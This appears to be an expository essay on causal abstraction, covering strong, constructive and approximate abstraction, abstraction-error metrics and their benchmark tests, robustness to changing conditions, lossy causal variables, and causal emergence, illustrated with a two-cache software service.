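A summary can also fail because its variables overlap. In a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, let one high-level variable count the black pixels in the upper half and another count those in the left half. If the upper count is set to 5,000, the whole upper half is black, so the left count can't be set below 2,500. A single count of all the black pixels that lie in the upper half, the left half or both avoids this problem and is a strong abstraction.

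A summary can be useful without being strong. For example, a physicist can describe an object near the ground by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, speed and height. Changing only the mass changes both energies, but it translates to no intervention in the high-level model, because with the right speed and height the object could still have any pair of energies. The summary is valid if the allowed interventions always set mass, speed and height together.

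**Constructive abstraction**, the strictest of these definitions, also requires a particular form for τ. Each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, the clusters don't overlap, and each high-level value depends only on its own cluster. The summary omits low-level variables outside the clusters. For the bill, M's cluster is c1 and c2, B is a cluster by itself, and latency is omitted. Someone who wants to change M therefore knows which parts of the service to change and which to leave alone.

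Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from minor technical exceptions. They don't prove this, and they give no example of a strong abstraction that isn't constructive. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice but also see uses for the weaker ones.

### Building a summary step by step

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every way of forming such clusters breaks down into at most three operations. A modeller can drop variables, merge several variables into one, and merge several values of a variable into one, such as treating scarlet and crimson as "red".

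Geiger and colleagues illustrate the operations with a small neural network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three intermediate units:

- y1 is x1 − x2 if that is positive, and otherwise 0.
- y2 is x2 − x1 if that is positive, and otherwise 0.
- y3 is x1 + x2.

The output is half the sum of the three units. For inputs x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, the units y1, y2 and y3 are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop y3, merge y1 and y2 into one variable, and reduce that variable to two values, which indicate whether x1 or x2 is larger. The result is an algorithm that compares the two inputs and outputs the larger one.

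The algorithm gives the same output as the network for every input, but the last merge fails the two-route test for changes to the comparison itself. If both models get the inputs 5 and 3 and the comparison is then set to "x2 is larger", the algorithm outputs 3. To make the matching change in the network, an experimenter sets y1 to 0 and y2 to some positive number. The network then outputs (y2 + 8)/2, which is always more than 4. Unlike the algorithm, the network never uses a comparison to choose between its inputs. So the summary is valid if the allowed interventions only set the inputs, but not if they also set the comparison.

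Someone who has checked that a high-level account of a program predicts its output for every input still knows little about what will happen if they change something in the middle of the program.

### Setting a value and rewriting a mechanism

The definitions so far concern interventions that set variables to particular values. Some code changes do this, such as changing a cache's expiry time from 60 seconds to 300. But an engineer who rewrites the function that decides which entries to discard changes how the function's output depends on its inputs. In a causal model, that means replacing an equation rather than setting a variable to a value.

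A summary that is valid for interventions that set variables' values can fail after a mechanism changes. Suppose the hosting company raises the price of cache 2's memory from 3 dollars to 5. The bill becomes 3·c1 + 5·c2, so two services with the same total M can have different bills. Replacing the 3 in B = 3·M with another number cannot fix the equation, because the bill is no longer a function of M. At the old price, the equation gave the correct bill for every change to the cache sizes.

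To cover changes like this, Geiger and colleagues distinguish three ways of changing a model. In their example, the variable X is a digit from 0 to 9, and the variable Y is true if X is greater than 5.

| Change | Effect on Y's equation | Result of making the change twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard intervention | Y becomes true whatever X is | Y is true |
| Soft intervention | a new equation: Y is true if X is at most 5 | Y is true if X is at most 5 |
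| Interventional | Y becomes the opposite of whatever its equation gave before | the original equation |

Here, the soft intervention and the interventional have the same effect when applied once. They differ when applied again because the interventional modifies the existing equation, while the soft intervention replaces it. Releasing a complete new version of a function is like a soft intervention, and patching the existing code, for example by doubling a retry limit, is like an interventional.

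When people set the values of two different variables, the order makes no difference, and when they set the same variable twice, only the later setting counts. Geiger and colleagues show that edits with both properties behave exactly like setting the values of a new set of variables, and that soft interventions on individual variables have both properties. This is why the rule by which the caching module discards entries can be a causal variable, with values such as "oldest first" and "least used first". An engineer who replaces one rule with another is setting that variable.

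Edits that build on existing code don't always have these properties. Suppose a service retries failed requests 3 times, and one patch adds a retry while another doubles the number. Applying them in that order gives 8 retries, but the opposite order gives 7. Some families of interventionals do behave like setting values. One example from Geiger and colleagues is fixing a single decimal digit of a number, since each digit then acts as a variable.

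If the allowed interventions include edits, the two-route test is the same, except that ω must also translate each edit. In the service, let s1 and s2 be the milliseconds that a gigabyte saves in each cache. As long as the deployment tool splits memory equally, latency is 200 − ((s1 + s2)/2)·M. Suppose an engineer rewrites cache 2's code so that s2 rises from 1 to 4. The matching high-level edit changes the slope from 2.5 to 4, so someone who knows about the edit can keep the summary valid. A manager who still uses L = 200 − 2.5·M will underestimate how much the next upgrade saves.

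Interventionals are also necessary when one low-level variable carries parts of several high-level ones, as often happens in neural networks. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, two units store two yes-or-no inputs as a mixture, with the axes rotated by 20 degrees. Neither unit corresponds to either input, so the inputs cannot be assigned separate clusters of units. Changing the stored value of only one input requires adjusting both units by amounts that depend on their current values. Geiger and colleagues do this by rotating the axes back, setting the input's value, and rotating again. The maps between levels must be restricted, however, because otherwise almost any network would count as implementing almost any algorithm.

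### Matching each mechanism to its own piece of the system

A constructive abstraction links high-level variables to clusters of low-level variables, but it need not link high-level mechanisms to separate low-level mechanisms. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level equation corresponds to a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. Running that arrangement and then applying τ to its output must give the same result as applying τ to the inputs and then using the high-level equation.

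Whether a constructive abstraction meets this condition depends on which low-level variables lie on causal paths into each cluster. The territory of a high-level variable X consists of the low-level variables in X's cluster and any others that can affect the cluster by a path that doesn't run through the clusters of X's high-level causes. For deterministic models, Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction extends to the level of mechanisms exactly when no variable's territory overlaps another variable's cluster. For models with random mechanisms, the territories must not overlap each other.

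The voting model meets both versions because each group's territory contains only its own voters and their random inputs. Changing how soccer moms respond to an advertisement therefore affects only one equation in the high-level model.

Lorenz and Tull also give an example in which the territories overlap. W affects a helper variable Z, which affects both X and Y. The high-level model leaves out Z and has separate equations from W to X and from W to Y. If all the mechanisms are deterministic, this is a valid mechanism-level abstraction, because both high-level equations can contain a copy of the helper. But the system has only one helper, so an engineer who rewrites it to change X will also change Y, and she couldn't predict this from the high-level model. Adding Z to W's cluster removes the overlap. For someone editing code, the stricter condition is therefore worth checking even when the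 program is deterministic, since it ensures that each low-level mechanism belongs to at most one high-level equation.

In another of their examples, a constructive abstraction fails to extend at all. At the low level, X affects the variables in Y's cluster but never changes the value that τ assigns to Y, so the high-level model has no arrow from X to Y. For example, a software module might receive a piece of data and currently make no visible use of it. The high-level model is right about every change to values, but if someone rewrites the module, the data could start to affect its output.

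Lorenz and Tull leave open how often useful abstractions found in practice meet the mechanism-level condition. They note that Englberger and Dhami independently arrived at essentially the same relation, after one necessary correction to their definition.

Lorenz and Tull restate the two-route test in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. The test becomes a requirement that the maps τ form a natural transformation, the field's standard notion of a consistent translation between two structures. This formulation covers exact transformations, constructive abstraction and several other definitions. It also separates definitions that translate high-level questions down from those that translate low-level interventions up. For example, the general question "what happens if we set M?" translates down to a question about setting the pair of caches, while the specific change of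 setting the caches to 20 and 10 gigabytes translates up to do(M = 30). The formulation does not determine which definition suits a given problem, and Lorenz and Tull say that researchers have reached no consensus on that.

### What someone changing the system can rely on

A valid abstraction predicts the effect of any allowed low-level change on every high-level variable as accurately as the low-level model does. Allowed changes that translate to the same high-level change have the same effect on those variables, so someone using the abstraction can choose the one that is cheapest to implement. For instance, a manager's forecast of the bill stays equally accurate whichever of the allowed caches her engineers choose.

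She has no such assurance about variables that the summary leaves out. The model with only M and B is a valid constructive abstraction of the service even though it omits latency, because neither M nor B depends on latency. But if an engineer moves 20 gigabytes from cache 1 to an empty cache 2, latency rises from 120 milliseconds to 180 while M and B stay the same. Anyone who cares about side effects has to include the variables they want to protect in the high-level model before testing it, and adding them may make the summary invalid.

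Validity also relates only the two models to each other, so a valid summary can repeat mistakes in the low-level model. The latency equation is wrong for very large caches, so every exact summary of it is wrong there too. With software, an engineer can avoid some of this risk by running the low-level route on the real program instead of a model of it. She can rarely try every change, though, so she still has to choose which ones to test.

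Exact transformations match probabilities rather than individual cases, and Rubenstein and colleagues leave open what these transformations imply about counterfactuals. A manager who asks whether yesterday's outage would have happened with more memory is asking a counterfactual question about one particular day. Uniform transformations and the stricter definitions are more useful for such questions because they match the models under each background condition. Lorenz and Tull describe a separate form of abstraction for counterfactual questions.

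A valid summary is not necessarily useful. For example, every model is an exact transformation of itself, which simplifies nothing. Rubenstein and colleagues provide no criterion for choosing among a system's valid summaries.

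## Measuring the error of a simpler causal model

Total cache size M is not a valid summary for latency, because two services with the same total can have different latencies. A manager with time for only one number might still do well with M if her mistakes are small. A high-level model's abstraction error is how far its predictions under interventions differ from what the low-level system does. If she can measure that error, she can decide how much to accept in exchange for a simpler model.

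Most scientific summaries give up some accuracy for simplicity. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, mention the ideal gas law, which real gases obey only approximately, and a model of El Niño that other researchers had learned from data. That model replaces wind speeds across the equatorial Pacific with one variable and sea surface temperatures with another. One state of the temperature variable matched what climate scientists call an El Niño, but the model's predictions were only approximate.

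### The worst case and the average

Beckers and colleagues start with a distance between two high-level states. The distance depends on what the user cares about, so a manager who doesn't mind wrong bills can give them no weight. They run the two-route test for every allowed low-level intervention and every background condition, and record the distance between the two results. If the largest distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. If the error is zero, the abstraction is exact.

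The equation L = 200 − 2.5·M is exact when the two caches are the same size. Otherwise, the true latency differs from the prediction by 1.5·(c2 − c1) milliseconds. If the engineers start with 10 gigabytes in each cache and add 10 more in total, the equation predicts 125 milliseconds however they divide the new memory.

| Gigabytes added to cache 1 | Gigabytes added to cache 2 | True latency (ms) | Error (ms) |
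| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 140 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 132.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 117.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 110 | 15 |

The worst error is 15 milliseconds. If every split is equally likely, the average error is 7.5.

The worst-case error can be too pessimistic. Someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but Beckers and colleagues point out that nobody means this by setting the temperature, and a heater with a fan will spread the warmth fairly evenly. They therefore also define an error that assigns a probability to each low-level way of making a high-level change, like the intervention kernel described earlier. They average the error over those ways and over background conditions, then take the largest average across the high-level changes. Another version measures the probability of a serious error and ignores small ones.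 With random splits, the manager's prediction is wrong by at least 10 milliseconds a third of the time.

Suppose she has promised a customer that latency will stay below 135 milliseconds. The model predicts 125, but given its worst-case error, latency could reach 140. She should use the worst-case error here, because a single breach would be serious and nothing stops an engineer from choosing the bad split. If she is planning dozens of upgrades across many similar services, and the splits are random, the average error is more useful. It measures how far off a typical forecast will be. Her forecast of the combined saving will be proportionally more accurate, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel.

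Both figures depend on assumptions about how the engineers allocate memory. If they may also move existing memory, they could put all 30 gigabytes in cache 2, and the error would be 45 milliseconds. If they put all the new memory in cache 1 with probability 0.8 and all of it in cache 2 otherwise, the prediction is off by 15 milliseconds for every upgrade, so the average error equals the worst case.

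The two criteria also favour different summaries for those engineers. A manager who always predicts 110 milliseconds is exactly right four times out of five and off by 30 milliseconds otherwise. Her average error is 6 milliseconds, compared with 15 for the equation, but her worst error is twice the equation's.

The order of simplification also matters. If the manager starts from an exact summary and then rounds its predictions by at most α, her total error is at most α. But if her engineers' low-level model is slightly wrong, an exact summary of it can magnify the error. For example, a model that is off by 1 millisecond can lead her to the wrong conclusion about whether latency meets a 150-millisecond target.

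### Ten systems with known explanations

Researchers have proposed many formulas for scoring a high-level model. In July 2026 Maxime Méloux and colleagues, in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested over thirty of them on ten simulated systems for which they already knew a correct high-level explanation. The systems include:

- a gas of 128 particles, summarized by the gas laws
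- individual predators and prey, summarized by equations for the two populations
- a network of genes, summarized by a rule with one cause and one effect
- a small transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) that a compiler had built from a known ranking program
- an early microprocessor, the MOS 6502, at three levels of detail

The other systems are two models of heat spreading, a model of a magnet and two electronic circuits. For each system, the researchers also made faulty explanations, for example by giving a gas law the wrong exponent or fixing one bit of the processor's register at zero. With a good metric, the error should be near zero for the correct explanation and clearly higher for the faulty one.

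Some of the metrics compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs, and others compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. A third group tests whether the system's internal states contain the information the explanation refers to. Only metrics that compare the models under interventions reliably separated correct explanations from faulty ones.

The researchers then built six small failures that are hard to detect from ordinary behaviour. In the table, CAE is their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, and the two columns before it show simpler alternatives.

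| What the system does | What the faulty summary claims | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE, omitted variables left alone | Full CAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A food resource changes the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The output also switches on when exactly one of two other variables is on | Those two variables do nothing | Missed | Missed | Caught |
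| m = 2x and z = m + 3 | m = 3x and z = ⅔·m + 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| x affects m and y separately | x affects y through m | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The output is on when m is at least 2, and inputs only ever make m 0 or 2 | The output is on when m is at least 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| x affects y through m | x affects m and y separately | Missed | Caught | Caught |

To calculate the Causal Abstraction Error, a program makes matching changes to the high-level and low-level models, drawn at random as described earlier, and averages the distances between their results. In some trials, it also sets the variables that the summary omits to random values. Omitting a variable implies that it doesn't matter, so any effect it has on the result counts as error. In the first failure, the error was near zero without this step and near one with it.

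Interchange intervention accuracy, developed for neural networks, uses states that the system produces itself. An experimenter runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. In the third failure, she might copy m from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The copied value is 10 in the system and 15 in the summary, but both output 13 because the summary's two mistakes cancel. Setting m to 6 in both reveals the error, because the system then outputs 9 and the summary outputs 7.

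Two of the results for interchange intervention accuracy are puzzling. Copying m between inputs should expose the sixth failure, because the copy changes y in the system but not in the summary. Copying states that ordinary inputs produce should not expose the fifth, because the two models disagree there only when m is 1. The exact tally may therefore depend on how the researchers implemented the metric and sampled the inputs.

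The benchmark also provides less evidence for perturbing omitted variables than its size suggests. In at least eight of the ten systems, the summary omits nothing that the program could perturb, so the full metric and the simpler version are the same test. Most of the evidence for the extra step comes from the first two small failures, which the researchers designed to need it. The step is still sound in principle, because testing only the variables in a summary cannot reveal the influence of a variable outside it.

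### Error that depends on the conditions

The same metric can compare two imperfect summaries. Méloux and colleagues scored the ideal gas law and the Van der Waals equation, a later correction for particle size and the attraction between particles. At low density, both have small errors when predicting pressure from volume and temperature (0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for Van der Waals). The ideal gas law does better at predicting volume from pressure and temperature (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature from pressure and volume (0.028 against 0.044), though each score is based on only ten samples.

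As the density rises, the error of the ideal gas law grows steadily, while the error of the Van der Waals equation stays below 0.05 up to a higher density. Beyond a density of about 0.45, in the simulation's units, both equations fail almost completely. The more complicated Van der Waals equation is therefore useful only at intermediate densities, since it adds little for thin gases and dense gases need a different model.

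Errors can also add up when people summarize a summary. Suppose a model of modules summarizes a model of functions with an error of 0.02, and a model of services summarizes the model of modules with an error of 0.03. Méloux and colleagues prove that the model of services then summarizes the model of functions with an error of at most 0.05. The proof requires a particular measure of distance between probability distributions, and it requires that the changes people test at each level correspond to those they test at the next.

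### The cost of finding a rare error

About 30 random interventions were enough to detect the faults in most of the systems, although the gas simulation needed more because its results are noisier. Thirty trials sufficed because those faults affected many cases. A fault that appears on a fraction p of cases escapes one random trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

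(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Share of cases with the error | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Thirty trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If 1 request in 10,000 triggered a fault, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail 100 times a day, and a tester would need almost 30,000 random trials to be reasonably sure of seeing the fault.

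Méloux and colleagues checked the relationship on the ranking transformer, which reports each number's position in order of size. Their faulty summary is wrong only when the first number in the sequence is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ for length ℓ. They calculated that a tester would need about 2.5ℓ trials, and their measurements for lengths from 2 to 15 followed a straight line. The formula above gives 5 trials for length 2 and 44 for length 15, so 2.5ℓ is slightly low for the longer sequences. The number of trials depended on how rare the triggering case was, not on the size of the transformer.

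That is somewhat encouraging for anyone testing a very large system, but larger systems often have more rare cases, which is why longer sequences in this experiment needed more trials.

Averaging can also hide a rare error that the trials did find. Méloux and colleagues count a summary as valid if its normalized score is 0.10 or less. A summary that is completely wrong in 1% of cases and right in the rest would score 0.01 and pass. They chose the average because it can be estimated by sampling, whereas random trials give only a lower limit on the worst-case error. Someone who cares about rare failures should therefore look at the largest error in the trials as well as the mean.

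She can also reduce the number of trials by choosing which conditions to test. An error that affects 1 request in 10,000 might affect half of the requests that arrive while a cache is empty. If she suspects this, she needs only five trials with an empty cache. To choose such conditions, she needs some idea of where the summary is likely to be wrong. Méloux and colleagues list methods that adapt the choice of interventions as future work.

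### Preparing for conditions to change

The measured error of a simpler causal model can grow when background conditions change. An exact transformation has to hold for only one probability distribution over those conditions, while a uniform transformation has to hold for every possible distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) propose an intermediate requirement, that the simpler model do well for every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one.

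Suppose an automatic allocator, which the manager can't control, divides new memory between the caches and has been putting 80% into cache 1. Each new gigabyte then saves 3.4 milliseconds on average. If the share could drift anywhere between 50% and 90%, the true saving could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.7 milliseconds. A manager who keeps using 3.4 could be off by as much as 0.9 milliseconds per gigabyte. If she uses 3.1, the midpoint of the range, she is never off by more than 0.6, but she is off by 0.3 even if the share stays at 80%.

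Felekis and colleagues automate this choice for abstraction maps that are weighted sums. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. One shifts the recorded background conditions, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the summary's error, and the other adjusts the map to reduce that error. The limit applies to the distance between the original and shifted distributions, which is roughly how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. If the limit is zero, the algorithm looks for a summary that fits only the observed conditions.

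They also derive how large the budget should be to contain the true conditions with high probability. The budget shrinks with more data, but slowly when there are many variables. With six variables in the low-level model, halving the budget takes about 64 times as much data.

In the simpler simulations, the robust method did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the test data resembled the training data, and better as more of the test data was corrupted with noise. In a nonlinear simulation, it did better even without corruption. On real measurements from battery manufacturing, with every test sample corrupted, its average squared error was 297, against 320 for the non-robust version. That difference is weak evidence, because these figures vary by about 150 or more from one test to the next. On coloured images of handwritten digits, the robust method's error was 215, against more than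 22,000 for the non-robust version and 471 for the best competing method.

The formula gave a budget of 61.7 for the images, but a budget of 20 did much better, with an error of 48. The researchers chose 20 based on its performance in the same tests, so someone applying the method to a new system shouldn't expect to find a budget that good in advance. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes beyond the budget, so the manager has to decide how far the allocator might drift before she can protect herself against it.

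### How much detail a person can use

A score measures how wrong a summary is, but not whether anyone should use it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their metric evaluates a given pair of models and the map between them, without showing whether the high-level model is simple enough or at an appropriate level, and that a contrived map could pass the test if it were complicated enough. To choose a level, a person also needs to know which errors would change what she does.

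David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo develop this idea in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. They argue that people should sometimes prefer lossy causal variables, which give up some information about the effect for simplicity, as "smoker or non-smoker" does in their cigarette example. Woodward's proportionality instead favours the variable that captures more of what the effect depends on.

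One test comes from decision theory. Suppose someone has to choose an action and can first pay to learn the value of a causal variable. The most she would pay is what that information is worth to her. If she would pay no more for the detailed variable than for the coarse one, the extra detail is worth nothing for her decision, even if it tells her something about the effect.

Describing the memory only by its total loses the same information about latency whatever the manager's target is, but whether that loss affects her decision to buy 10 gigabytes depends on the target. If her target is 145 milliseconds, the purchase will meet it however the engineers divide the memory, since latency will be between 110 and 140. Learning the split would not change her decision, so she should pay nothing for it. If her target is 130, the purchase works only if at least 3⅓ gigabytes go into cache 1, so she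 would pay something to know the split.

Kinney and Lombrozo present this as an objection on Woodward's own terms. Woodward values causal information because it helps people manipulate and control things, but a person may have no use for the additional control. He had written that proportionality should not depend on what particular people want. Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that anyone can separate the two, since even "smoking causes lung cancer" is valuable because people want to avoid cancer.

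In his reply, Woodward finds their proposal "mostly plausible" but separates it from cases like temperature and pressure, where the summary loses almost nothing, whatever a person's goals. When there is a real loss, he distinguishes two reasons for accepting it. One is that the coarser claim applies to more situations, and the other is that detail takes effort to collect, remember and communicate. He doubts that there is one correct way to weigh detail against these other goals, and asks how a theory should proceed if everyone weighs them differently.

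This is a serious problem for a general theory of how people ought to reason, but much less serious for a manager with a latency target, because she can write down how bad each kind of mistake would be for her. Woodward suggests treating a decision-maker with a known loss function separately from people whose preferences researchers have to infer.

Kinney and Lombrozo noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had directly tested whether people choose lossy variables for general causal claims. They could cite only indirect evidence. For example, people navigating past obstacles to a goal leave irrelevant details out of their mental picture of the route. Some of that evidence suggests that leaving things out can cause errors. When people estimate how likely an effect is given one cause, they tend to forget other causes that could also produce it, so they tend to underestimate its probability.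 In another study, people asked for explanations tended to rely on a single feature that covered most cases rather than a clumsier list that covered all of them.

They have since run the experiments. *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (2023) reports three studies in which a total of 1,391 participants chose between causal models. All else being equal, participants preferred the more compressed model, and they also tolerated some loss of information. The first result fits the parsimony condition that Woodward later dropped, since people did not treat surplus detail as harmless. The essay had predicted the second. *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) presents the full theory, in which the best balance between compression and information depends on how valuable the information is to a given person in a given situation.

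These findings concern which models people choose, not how well people act on them. A preference for short descriptions could be a sensible response to limited memory, or it could be a habit that makes people overlook exceptions. To find out which, researchers would have to give people coarse and fine models of the same system, ask them to change the system, and compare the results.

Listeners can also infer something about a speaker from a coarse claim. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value* (2024), Kinney and Lombrozo compare the claim that living in a neighbourhood with many children increases bicycle purchases with the claim that living in an *affluent* neighbourhood with many children does. The second suggests that the speaker gives affluence a prominent place in thinking and making decisions about society. Similarly, if an engineer reports only that "more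 cache" reduces latency, the manager may reasonably conclude that the engineer thinks the split is unimportant, though the engineer may never have considered it.

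## Finding high-level variables in a system nobody has described

The manager of the two-cache service could propose M or W as a variable because she already knew that the service has two caches. Researchers have no list of parts for a brain or a trained neural network. They can record millions of numbers from either without knowing which combinations to treat as one variable. Several methods search for such combinations automatically, but some of the variables they find score well and still mislead the people who rely on them.

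### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning groups micro-states into the values of a macro-variable. Two micro-states share a value if setting the system to either one gives every outcome the same probability. The weighted total W groups pairs of cache sizes by latency in the same way, but it was easy to find because the service's equations were known.

Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt demonstrate the method in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* on a simulated experiment in which an experimenter shows images to 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the image makes half of the neurons fire together in a pulse, with probability 0.8. A vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a rhythm of 30 beats per second, also with probability 0.8. The other neurons don't respond to the images, but half the time they fire in their own rhythm. The program that analyses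 the recordings has no information about bars, pulses or rhythms, and it receives the neurons in shuffled order.

1. The experimenter shows 10,000 images and records one response to each. She chooses the images, so each showing is an intervention.
2. The program estimates how probable each of the 10,000 responses would be after each of the 10,000 images. It has seen only one response per image, so it has to assume that similar images have similar effects.
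3. It groups images that give the responses similar probabilities, and it groups responses that are similarly probable after every image.
4. It makes too many groups on purpose. It then counts how often each group of responses follows each group of images, and merges groups whose counts nearly match.
5. It trains a classifier on the result, so that it can assign new images and responses to groups.

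The program ends with the correct four groups of images and four groups of responses. The two bars act independently, so the true probabilities are as follows.

| Image contains | No response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both bars | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

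A program that grouped the responses by how they look would have split every group in two, according to whether the irrelevant neurons were in rhythm. Grouping responses by how the images affect them avoids this. Chalupka and colleagues also prove that no coarser grouping preserves everything about how the images affect the responses. But their rule for grouping responses, applied literally, is stricter than most people would want. It separates two responses if one is always twice as likely as the other, even though no choice of image changes that ratio.

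An experimenter who cares only about the pulse can merge the responses into "pulse" and "no pulse", which divides the images into those with a horizontal bar and those without. The presence of a vertical bar is an ambiguous cause of the pulse, because an image with one produces a pulse with probability 0.8 or 0, depending on whether it also has a horizontal bar. A second algorithm finds all such simpler pairs of cause and effect by trying every way of merging the groups of responses. There are 15 ways to do this with four groups but 115,975 with ten, so the search soon requires a lot of computation.

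The method can only find differences that the experiment includes. Chalupka and colleagues knew about the bars when they made their images, and they included 2,500 of each kind. If an experimenter used no images with vertical bars, the program would find two groups instead of four, and nothing in its output would suggest that any were missing. The method also assumes that the measurements don't already lump together states with different effects. Chalupka and colleagues leave open what happens when this assumption fails.

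### Using passive records to save experiments

Data recorded without intervention are often easier to collect than experimental data. The same grouping program can run on them, but confounding may then affect its groups. Suppose an animal chooses what to look at. When it is hungry, it looks at pictures of food more often, and hunger also changes how its neurons fire. In the recorded data, pictures with food will predict different responses from pictures without food, even if the pictured food has no effect on the neurons. The program might then find eight groups of images, one for each combination of bars and food, when the images have only four different effects.

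Chalupka and colleagues prove in their coarsening theorem that, apart from a set of exceptions with measure zero, states that predict the same outcomes in passive records also have the same effects under intervention. Groups based on these records can therefore be too fine but are almost never too coarse. Instead of testing all 10,000 images, the experimenter can show one from each of the eight groups often enough to estimate its effects, then merge the groups whose results match.

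An exception arises only if a hidden influence exactly cancels the difference between two states' effects. "Measure zero" means that a system with randomly chosen probabilities would have no chance of being an exception. But people don't choose the properties of software at random, and they often build controllers to cancel something. Suppose each extra unit of traffic adds 4 milliseconds to the service's latency, and an automatic controller responds by adding a gigabyte to cache 1, which removes 4 milliseconds. Recorded latency will be 150 milliseconds at every size of cache 1. The program will put all the sizes in one group, and an engineer who tests only one member of that group will conclude that cache 1 doesn't affect latency. She can guard against this mistake by testing at least two very different members of each group with the controller switched off.

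### Searching for the scale with the most information

Causal emergence, a theory that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed with colleagues, offers a way to choose between levels by giving each level a score. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses effective information, which measures how much setting the system's present state tells someone about its next state. For a system with n states,

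EI = (1/n) · Σ D(effects of state i ‖ average effects)

The term D measures, in bits, how much the outcome probabilities after setting state i differ from the average outcome probabilities when the experimenter sets every state equally often. A state whose outcome probabilities match the average contributes nothing.

Hoel describes a family of systems in which every state but one leads at random to any state in that group, and the last state always leads to itself. In the version with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and state 4 leads to itself. If the system is set to each state equally often, each of the four states comes next with probability 1/4. Setting the system to state 1 raises the probability of three of the outcomes from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits of information, and the same is true of states 2 and 3. Setting it to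 state 4 raises the probability of one outcome from 1/4 to 1, which gives log₂(4) = 2 bits. The effective information is the average over the four states, (3 · 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro-state A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, each setting scores 1 bit, so the coarse description scores 1 bit, against 0.81 for the fine one. Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. It grows with the number of states, so with 1,000 of them the fine description scores only 0.011 bits and the coarse one still scores 1.

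The gain comes from how often the experimenter sets each state. If she sets the four micro-states equally often, she sets A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. If she sets A and B equally often, she sets state 4 half the time and each of the other states a sixth of the time. Under either choice, the score is the same at both levels.

| How often she sets each state | Fine description (bits) | Coarse description (bits) |
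| --- | --- | --- |
| States 1 to 4: 1/4 each (so A: 3/4, B: 1/4) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A and B: 1/2 each (so states 1 to 3: 1/6 each, state 4: 1/2) | 1 | 1 |

Hoel compares the fine score from the top row with the coarse score from the bottom row. Gebharter and Eronen proved that when interventions are matched, a macro-variable can never carry more information about an effect than the micro-variables beneath it.

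Hoel connects the theory to channel capacity, Claude Shannon's term for the most information that any choice of inputs can send through a noisy channel. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, and an experimenter can reach it at either level. The coarse description is useful because it shows her that she can do so by setting the system to state 4 half the time.

*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's article, also objects that the macro-variables the theory picks out can be highly ambiguous, and that leaving variables out before summarizing can give a different model from leaving them out afterwards. A change to the four-state system illustrates both problems. Suppose states 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, state 3 leads to state 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to 1 or 2, and state 4 stays put. Under Hoel's rule, do(A) picks one of A's micro-states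 at random, so A appears to lead to B with probability 0.1. The two-state description still looks better, scoring 0.76 bits against 0.69 for the four-state one. But the probability that do(A) leads to B is 0.3 if the experimenter uses state 3, and 0 if she uses state 1 or 2.

Someone who applied the two-state model ten times over would predict that a system that starts in A has a 65% chance of having reached B. The true figure is 10%, because the system can only leave A on the first step. Working through the ten steps at the fine level and then grouping the states would have given the right answer. (Hoel also allows models that leave states out. A model without state 3 scores a full bit, but nobody could use it to predict what happens after state 3.)

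Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, reply that the result doesn't depend on effective information or on setting every state equally often. They found causal emergence with all of the more than a dozen measures of causal strength they examined, which came from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields. They also considered setting each state as often as it occurs naturally, setting all states equally often, and setting only states close to the current one. They report that this choice generally made no difference to whether causal emergence appeared.

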